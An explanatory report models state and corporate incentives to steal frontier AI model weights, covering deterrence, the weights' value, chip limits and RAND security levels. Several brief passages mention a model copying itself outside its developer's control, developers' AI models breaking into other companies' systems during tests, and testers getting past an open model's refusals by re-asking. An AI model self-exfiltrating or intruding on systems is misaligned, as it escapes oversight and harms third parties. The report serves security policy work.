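# Security spending and state-backed theft of frontier AI model weights

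## Who might steal frontier model weights, and how the decision can be modelled

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, and training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Governments and security specialists therefore worry that a foreign intelligence service or a rival company might copy the weights instead of paying to train a comparable model. How much protection is worth buying, and whether the threat of prosecution or sanctions adds to it, depends on how a would-be thief weighs the gain against the cost and the risk.

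### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, software adjusts the weights in small steps, using enormous quantities of text and other data, to improve the model's outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones to answer every user's request. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as, in effect, a single computer file. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive.

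Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of that file. The copy is identical to the original, which stays where it was, so the developer can keep serving its customers and may not notice the theft. The developer loses exclusivity and cannot get it back. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. The same is true of stolen weights, and the thief can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

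Politicians sometimes use "model theft" to mean distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. For example, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, targets distillation. Unlike weight theft, which yields the model itself, distillation yields only an imitation of its behaviour.

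*Certified Safe* treats possession of the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the expense. That is roughly right for running the model, but it overstates what the thief has learned. Developers who publish their weights usually keep back the training code and data, as Bengio and colleagues note, so outsiders can use and modify such a model without learning how to build its successor. A thief is in a similar position and may be worse off, because a published model normally comes with the software that runs it. Someone who has copied only the weights must also steal or write that software and work out how the numbers fit together. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes a more careful judgement from the research organisation RAND, that a thief could use the model at a tiny fraction of its training cost in some cases, though not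 all.

How a thief can use stolen weights also depends on how many chips it has. A few dozen analysts can share a modest cluster, but a commercial service with millions of users needs data centres. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in comments that leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. A shortage like this makes stealing a finished model more attractive, because the thief skips a training run it lacks the chips for, but it also limits how widely the thief can use the model.

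### States, firms, and firms with a state behind them

Bengio and colleagues list possible attackers from amateur hackers up to nation-states. Developers' present defences probably stop the weaker ones. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of protection. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify this. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that protection at about that level can deter criminals but may not stop a state. The harder cases are therefore governments and rival companies.

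A state intelligence service has its own hackers, can recruit or pressure employees, and can wait years for an opening. The victim's courts cannot reach its officers at home. It also doesn't need to earn money from the model or show it to anyone, since it can use the weights secretly for military or intelligence work. In the opinion piece *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) judges that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI laboratories. He infers this from a long record of Chinese theft of intellectual property, including from large technology firms. That record makes an interest in weights plausible, but it doesn't show how often these services try to steal weights or how often they succeed.

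American legislators worry about employees as much as about hackers. *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April 2026 senators sent identical letters to nine companies, asking how they vet staff in privileged roles and how many Chinese nationals have direct or indirect access to weights. An employee who copies the weights is usually stealing them for someone else, because very few individuals own the chips needed to run a frontier model.

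A firm acting alone is in a weaker position than a state because it wants a product to sell. It must offer the model to customers while hiding where it came from, and courts or sanctions offices can reach its foreign revenue, suppliers and staff. It also lacks an intelligence service's means, so it would have to rely on hired hackers or a bribed employee.

Many real cases might fall between these two. A state can help a firm by lending it operators or passing on what its own services have taken, or it can tolerate the firm's conduct and decline to prosecute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting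 capabilities from American models, potentially with their government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). These accusations come from one side in a rivalry and concern distillation rather than weight theft. They make state tolerance of weight theft easier to imagine, but they don't show that any took place.

Analysts also often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires domestic companies to assist state intelligence work, as Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) explains. The government could therefore obtain weights that a firm holds, which gives it a reason to ignore theft by the firm, although the law does not oblige it to help firms steal.

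### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. The closest is a claim by the founders of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. They said that national security officials and data-centre operators had told them of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, which reported the claim in April 2025, names neither the company nor what the attackers took, so the theft may not have involved weights. Attackers have reached related targets. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that criminal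 gangs had hacked the chip designer Nvidia and gained access to intellectual property.

In autumn 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Alper reports in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Alper writes that the public knows of only a few cases in which malicious actors may have stolen weights, and she names none. Her statement is less precise than the finding of Bengio and colleagues but does not contradict it.

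Thefts of model weights may not usually come to light, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the victim will not find anything missing, and a state that uses the copy in secret gives no sign of having it. A company that does find an intrusion has commercial reasons to keep quiet. In their April letters, the senators asked whether the companies have policies to notify the US government when they detect a security threat (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that their own AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The Next Web observed that every one of these incidents became public because the company disclosed it, and no regulator caught any.

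Officials may also know things they do not publish. Bengio and colleagues note that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, so a government could find out about a theft before the victim does. The victim could also find out first. Wasil and colleagues saw critical gaps in the US government's ability to detect such threats, and proposed regular interviews with developers' employees and resident auditors inside the companies.

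Under these conditions, the absence of news is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a successful theft has a 30% chance of becoming public within a year, and that an observer begins the year believing there is a 20% chance of one. After a year without news, the observer should still put the chance that one occurred at about 15%. Nobody may have tried, several states may have tried and failed, or one may have succeeded and kept it secret. A company deciding how much to spend on security cannot tell from the absence of news which of these happened, so it has to reason about the thief's incentives instead.

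### The decision rule

The simplest way to do so comes from the economics of crime, which treats an offender as someone who compares expected gains with expected losses. A thief tries to take the weights if

p × V − C − E > 0

where p is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is the value of the weights to this particular thief, C is the cost of the operation, and E is the expected penalty. The cost falls due whether or not the operation works, which is why p multiplies only V. The expected penalty is the chance that someone detects the attempt, attributes it and acts on it, multiplied by the damage that this does to the thief. A failed attempt can bring a penalty too, so p does not multiply E either.

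Rearranging gives a break-even chance of success, p\* = (C + E) / V. The thief goes ahead when it believes its chance of success is higher than p\*. Because p\* falls as V rises, a very valuable model is worth trying to steal even when success is unlikely.

V is the gain over what the thief would have had anyway, so it is low for a firm that could build or imitate something nearly as good, however much the model cost to train. C includes what the thief's hackers would otherwise have achieved against other targets, which for a busy intelligence service may exceed the money spent. The rule assumes a single attempt by a thief who is indifferent to risk and can put a price on military advantage. It depends on the thief's own estimate of each quantity, which may be wrong.

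### An illustrative case

The following example is invented, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer has spent $1 billion training a frontier model. A rival state and a rival firm based there are each considering stealing the weights. The state faces a 25% chance of a penalty that would cost it $200 million. The firm, acting alone, faces a 25% chance of losing $400 million in fines and foreign business. If the state backs the firm, the state's operators raise the firm's chance of success from 2% to 20%, and the state's protection cuts the firm's chance of punishment from 25% to 10%.

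| Illustrative figures, $ million | Rival state | Rival firm alone | Rival firm with state backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights (V) | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of success (p) | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Expected gain (p × V) | 400 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of the operation (C) | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected penalty (E) | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Net expected gain | +250 | −110 | +40 |
| Break-even chance of success (p\*) | 7.5% | 24% | 12% |

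In this example, the state tries to steal the weights, but the firm tries only if the state provides both operators and protection. With operators alone, the firm's net gain is −$20 million, and with protection alone it is −$50 million.

A defender can change these results in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages theft by making it more costly (raising C) or less likely to succeed (lowering p). To deter the illustrative state this way, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success below 7.5% or raise the cost of the operation above $350 million. Deterrence by punishment discourages theft by threatening a penalty afterwards, which raises E. The assumed penalty of $200 million is too small to deter the state, which would still come out $100 million ahead even if punishment were certain. At a 25% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion. The firm with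 state backing is easier to deter, because raising its chance of punishment from 10% back to 25% is enough to make it expect a loss, even with the state's operators carrying out the theft.

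## What stolen weights are worth to a state or a firm

The illustrative case assumed that the weights were worth $2 billion to the state and $500 million to the firm. A real thief has to estimate this value, V, and a developer trying to predict the thief's decision has to guess it. V is only the gain over what the thief would have had anyway, so it depends on what the thief wants the model for, how many chips it can run the model on, and how soon it would have had an equally good model without stealing.

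### What a thief could do with the copy

*Why Steal Model Weights?* lists possible motives for theft, in what Banerjee calls a hastily written list. It includes activists who publish the weights on principle and a model that copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. The other motives are gains that a state or a firm might seek.

Selling access to the model, as its developer does, is the most obvious of these. Banerjee thinks it would earn little. He argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips and too little scale to match OpenAI's prices, and that if the thief offered a model the public had not yet seen, the developer could release it too and win the customers back. The thief has no training bill to recover, but the developer has already paid that bill, so in a price war it can cut its price to the cost of running the model. A public service would also expose the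 theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into a suspected rival's service and check for the reaction.

Someone selling stolen access would also compete with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported some relevant prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 at list prices with either of two closed models from Anthropic. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

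Banerjee's argument is weaker in a market that American developers do not serve, because the thief would face only local rivals, but such a market may not be worth much yet. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

A state may have more use for a version of the model without safeguards. Monitoring and bans on users stop working once the model runs on the thief's own computers, and training to refuse dangerous requests is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, as AISI notes. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses. An intelligence service also gains privacy, because it can enter details of its targets into its own copy instead of sending them to an American company's servers.

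Yet a state can already get a private model with few safeguards by downloading an open-weight one. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the tasks, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again. A stolen model is therefore worth only the capability it adds over open-weight models. That extra capability may be worth very little for sorting through intercepted messages, but it could be worth a lot for breaking into well-defended networks. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

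A thief could also sell the weights to another state. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts the figure, partly because free models are close behind. There are also few possible buyers, since a buyer needs enough chips to use the weights. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. The buyer could also pass the weights on, and each additional holder makes the victim more likely to find out. Resale might add something to V for a state that steals the weights for other reasons, but it looks like a poor reason to steal them in the first place.

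Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer has not yet released, particularly one that speeds up AI research. He imagines a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally to make its research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole such a model could speed up its own research in the same way. Thieves may also get only one chance if developers tighten security after the first theft, and a thief that expects this has a further reason to wait for such a model. Banerjee raises that possibility, but he would not be surprised if thieves had many chances.

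The weights alone teach a thief little about how the developer built the model, but Banerjee writes that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat trade secrets if asked the right questions. A commenter on his post doubted that current models contain such secrets, but thought a thief might recover some of the training data. Banerjee also points out that an attacker able to reach the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. In that case, counting the secrets as part of the weights' value would overstate it.

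Even an AI model that is very good at research needs chips to run experiments. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A thief with far fewer chips might get ideas five times as fast but be unable to test them at that rate. Research gains can also build on one another, so their value is hard to express as a fixed sum per month.

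### How far chips limit the thief

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Estimates of China's share of the world total differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Chinese companies with just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Another Epoch AI estimate, about 10%, uses customs records and domestic production to count the chips that ended up in China. With the American share at 72%, the 10% estimate implies that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, well below the 16 times that 80,000 Hours gives.

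Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million by adding up the work that China's chips do. A colleague of its author got 2.7 million by counting the chips themselves and including estimated access to Western cloud services. The two totals may be close by luck, because the 2.8 million figure depends on the assumption that a fifth of China's AI chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

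The number of chips a thief needs depends on how it uses the stolen weights. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of that capacity served its roughly one billion users, that took about 870,000. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 431,000 installed for running models of all kinds, from chatbots to video recommendations. A Chinese service on OpenAI's scale would therefore need about twice that number. A service 40% as large would need about 350,000, more than four times the 81,000 that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. A determined government could probably still find 350,000 by diverting an eighth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total stock of chips, much of which is idle or not yet in service.

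Espionage needs far fewer chips. The simulated attack in AISI's price comparison used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100-equivalent chip processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour, so one such attack would occupy a chip for about 125 hours. Ten thousand attacks in a month would need about 1,700 chips. A large frontier model might need several times as many, but a state could still supply them easily.

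Renting chips abroad helps a lagging firm train and serve its own models more than it helps the firm use stolen ones. 80,000 Hours describes rented chips in foreign data centres as the largest channel through which Chinese firms get American computing power, and gives the example of Tencent, which rents from the American company Oracle. A firm that ran stolen American weights on Oracle's machines would put the evidence within reach of an American court.

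Chinese production is also unlikely to remove the limit on computing power soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei would raise the 2028 figure to only about 11%. However, ChinaTalk notes that training takes China's best chips, so the country may have plenty for running models while it struggles to train the next generation.

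### How long the advantage lasts

A stolen model adds value only until the thief could have obtained an equal one anyway, either by training it or by downloading one that someone else published. V therefore depends as much on how far followers trail the leader as on the quality of the stolen model.

The broadest measurement of how far open-weight models lag the best models comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap in score was 8 points, similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is a lenient test, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5% of the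 statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

AISI published a narrower comparison, of hacking ability, in July 2026. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against whole networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

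In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI used a different test, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again since AISI's measurement. Epoch AI has also compared models by country, and estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

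All of these estimates probably understate the lead that a thief would gain. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them to public benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do, so open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although technical faults at the companies that host open models may exaggerate it on private tests. Epoch AI also notes that leading developers do not always release their best models, so comparisons of released models can miss part of their lead. That part matters most to a thief who wants an unreleased model.

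In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 separates two measures of how far a follower trails the leader. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. Nearly all published figures measure the backward-looking gap, but a thief cares about the forward-looking one, which has to be forecast. The two are equal only if the follower keeps a steady distance. The wait may be much longer than past lags suggest after a sudden jump by the leader, or shorter if followers are speeding up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can already do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its rapid revenue growth.

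### Working out V

For a model that is already on the market, these considerations reduce to a short formula:

V = a × s × (L − d)

Here a is the monthly advantage that the thief would gain if it had all the chips it wanted, s is the share of that use its chips can actually serve, L is the lead in months, and d is the time it takes to steal the weights and get the model running. Suppose that the illustrative state values the advantage at $500 million a month, has chips for 40% of the use it would like to make of the model, and faces a six-month lead, of which it loses one month to the theft and the setting up. Then

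V = $500 million × 0.4 × (6 − 1) = $1,000 million.

The result equals the illustrative developer's training bill only by coincidence, because the formula does not include the cost of training. It is also half the $2,000 million assumed earlier, which fits a model stolen five months before its release. If the state would otherwise have its own equal model six months after the release, the theft puts the state 11 months ahead. Setting up takes one month, which leaves ten months of use instead of five.

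The table below varies one input at a time. The last column applies the decision rule with the state's other figures kept at a 20% chance of success, a $100 million operation cost and a $50 million expected penalty.

| Illustrative case (rival state) | V, $ million | Net expected gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, base figures | 1,000 | +50 |
| Monthly advantage of $250 million instead of $500 million | 500 | −50 |
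| Chips for 20% of the desired use instead of 40% | 500 | −50 |
| Chips for 80% | 2,000 | +250 |
| Lead of four months instead of six | 600 | −30 |
| Lead of seven months | 1,200 | +90 |
| Three months to steal and deploy instead of one | 600 | −30 |
| Model stolen five months before release | 2,000 | +250 |

With these costs and odds, the state attempts the theft only if V exceeds $750 million. The base case is not far above that, so several modest changes reverse the decision. Setting up takes a month however long the lead is, so when the lead falls by a third, from six months to four, V falls by 40%. Published lags range from four months to seven, and that difference alone is enough to change whether this state steals a released model.

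The formula also treats the $500 million as an average over the months of use, but the advantage would shrink as the thief's own models improved. If the advantage started at $500 million on the day of release and fell steadily to zero over the six months, V would be only about $417 million, and the state would not steal the released model.

The monthly advantage is the hardest input to estimate and the one on which a state and a firm differ most. A firm counts extra profit, but a state also counts military and intelligence gains that have no market price. Two officials could reasonably value early warning of a rival's plans very differently, and an outsider is unlikely to know which value the state used.

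A firm also has fewer chips than the country it belongs to. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Suppose that the illustrative firm gains $250 million a month at full scale and has enough chips for 20% of that scale. A model stolen five months before release is then worth $250 million × 0.2 × 10 months = $500 million to the firm, the figure assumed earlier. A released model is worth half as much, $250 million. At that value, the firm would expect to lose $10 million on the theft, even with a friendly state's operators and protection. But if the state also lent the firm enough chips to reach 40% of full scale, the released model would be worth $500 million, and the firm would again expect to gain $40 million.

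## How security spending changes the cost and odds of theft

A developer has little control over what its weights are worth to a thief, but its defences affect the cost of the operation (C) and the chance that it succeeds (p).

### How much security is enough

In the illustrative case, the released model was worth $1,000 million to the rival state. If we leave penalties aside for now, the state attempts the theft whenever p × V exceeds C. The table compares three grades of security that the developer might buy.

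| Illustrative case (V = $1,000 million) | Chance of success (p) | Expected gain (p × V), $ million | Cost of the operation (C), $ million | Net expected gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | 60% | 600 | 50 | +550 |
| Strong security | 20% | 200 | 150 | +50 |
| State-resistant security | 10% | 100 | 150 | −50 |

At an operation cost of $150 million, the state's break-even chance of success, which is the threshold for deterring it, is

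p\* = C / V = $150 million / $1,000 million = 0.15.

The earlier figures for this model gave the same threshold, because a $100 million operation cost and a $50 million expected penalty also add up to $150 million.

Strong security cuts the state's expected gain from $550 million to $50 million, which is still enough for the state to attempt the theft. The spending still benefits the developer, because the chance of losing the weights falls from 60% to 20%. State-resistant security lowers the state's chance of success by only another ten percentage points, but the state then stops trying, so the chance of a theft falls from 20% to zero. If the developer spends slightly too little to deter the state, the state still tries and may succeed.

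The threshold also depends on the model. If the state could steal the model five months before release, when it is worth $2,000 million, the threshold would be 7.5%. Security that deterred theft of the released model would still leave the state with an expected gain of $50 million from stealing it early.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the most widely used description of what different grades of security involve. It is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies, and lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to reach the weights or get closer to them. These fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the main defences, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI (which RAND takes to include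 distillation), reaching or eavesdropping on protected networks, physical intrusion, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level should stop one class and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, regular software updates, basic staff training |
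| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Best industry practice throughout the company, weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights inside the chip during use, four independent layers |
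| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND describes a system at any of the first four levels as one that can "likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The same state can be the attacker at both level 4, which covers standard operations, and level 5, which covers top-priority ones. RAND estimates that leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but that each gives top priority to only a handful. A more valuable model is more likely to be a top-priority target, so a higher V can raise the security level the developer needs.

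The scale does not give a value for p. In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) estimates, for example, that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. These estimates assume a victim with only level 1 security and count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Stealing the weights from a better-defended developer would usually require several such steps.

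RAND warns that spending on one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because the categories often give a thief separate routes to the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief can try three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 49%. Halving the chance of success on one route reduces this only to 42%, while halving it on all three reduces it to 27%. When a single route has several layers of defence, the thief has to get through every one. If each layer independently stops half of the attempts that reach it, four layers let through about 6% and eight let through 0.4%. Real layers are rarely independent, and an employee with legitimate access may already be past several of them.

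Raising the cost of theft (C) is harder against a state than against a criminal group. States keep stocks of hacking tools and undisclosed software flaws, so one more operation costs them much less than building the capability from nothing. C also includes the risk that using a flaw will reveal it to other targets.

Reusable tools also make repeat attempts cheaper. Suppose $120 million of the illustrative state's $150 million pays for reusable preparation, and the other $30 million is the cost of each attempt. Against state-resistant security, a single attempt still loses $50 million on average, but a state prepared to make a second attempt if the first fails gains $13 million on average. If each new attempt takes a month, during which V falls by $200 million, the state must be prepared to make up to three attempts to expect a profit. A 10% chance of success per attempt therefore deters this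 state only if the developer notices a failed attempt and makes the preparation useless for the next one.

### Where developers stand

According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter for its December 2026 report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has researched both companies' defences, as saying the companies were "not even fully" at level 3, Gupta reports.

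Anthropic responded that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Anthropic also said it limits what it publishes about its defences to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI and RAND did not immediately reply to Reuters. An outside assessment can miss defences that a company keeps secret, but Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, Gupta writes. Anthropic also believed that no other leading developer had sufficient protections, although it presumably knows less about its competitors' defences than about its own.

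In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats the standard must address. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Developers do not seem to have moved far up the scale since then. In the talk *Security*, given the same month, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, while a few might have begun on level 4. Neither her estimate nor the newspaper's is based on a published audit, so the comparison is rough.

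Keeping defences secret makes an attack harder to plan, but it can also weaken deterrence. A state decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of the odds of success. If it underestimates the defences, it may attempt a theft that better information would have discouraged.

### Why level 5 takes years to prepare

In 2024, RAND judged that several priority measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, were feasible within a year. Level 5 was not yet possible because it required equipment that nobody had developed, and probably help from national security agencies.

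*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what level 5 would require, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The assumed adversary has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. In the illustrative case, a state would not spend $1 billion to steal the released model, because even certain success would only recover the money. The standard is mainly meant to protect a more valuable target, a developer close to automating AI research.

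The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate level 5 within six months of deciding to. A developer could then delay the most disruptive restrictions until a model justified them, but it would have to start preparing well before that point because some requirements take years to meet.

The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" that are each confined to a single facility. It borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, including controlled entrances and shielding against stray signals. Adding all this to a finished data centre may be impractical. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that their owners could not bring up to the necessary standard.

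Developers also have to plan for chip security early. The draft requires AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the surrounding computer or has physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip security is not designed to address physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to involve chip makers while they are still designing the hardware.

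Staff vetting is also slow, and the draft leaves open whether private companies can do it well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, however, argues that level 5 requires authority and capabilities that only a government has, which also affects who should pay.

Some of the draft's measures delay the thief. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave. At 100 kilobytes a second, an invented figure, an enclave could send about 17,000 words of text a second, but copying a two-terabyte file of weights would take 231 days. By then the six-month lead in the illustrative case would have passed, and the copy would be worthless to the state. A thief could shorten the wait by compressing the file or using several connections at once. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely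 useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely restrict legitimate use.

The limits could also obstruct the developer's own work. Training one model across several sites means moving large amounts of data between them, and under the draft, any data above the limit must be moved on encrypted physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make such training infeasible, and list the security of long-distance connections as an open question.

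### Whether state-resistant security is feasible

The experts whom RAND consulted agreed on most of what levels 1 and 2 require but were deeply divided over levels 4 and 5. At the extremes, some thought that the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagrees with the pessimists but takes their arguments seriously. An attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one to work, and states can spend heavily. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about $1 billion, and it succeeded although Iran had gone to great lengths to protect the site.

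The pessimists also argue that strong security would slow research too much. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company in that position cannot accept a measure that halves its research speed or drives its researchers to a rival. It also cannot limit its staff to people with government security clearances, because many of its essential researchers are not American citizens. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, agrees that the clearance process is too slow for the industry and that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

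Brundage answers that weights are unusually well suited to protection. The file is very large, so moving it takes time, and almost nobody needs direct access to it. Researchers and customers can send requests to a model while the weights stay in a guarded data centre. He compares the weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which billions of people rely on without handling them. He would not try to protect most research ideas, because a departing employee can carry them in their head. He also expects security costs to fall as companies share methods and governments fund research.

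The comparison with keys is only partly convincing. A key is tiny and performs one narrow operation, whereas thousands of chips may have to read a model's weights to serve the public. RAND says that level 5 security for models in public use needs further research, and Thiergart asks whether a developer could serve a model to users at that level. Brundage's argument is stronger for a model a developer uses only internally, because it has fewer users and fewer outside connections. Such a model is probably also the one a state would most want to steal.

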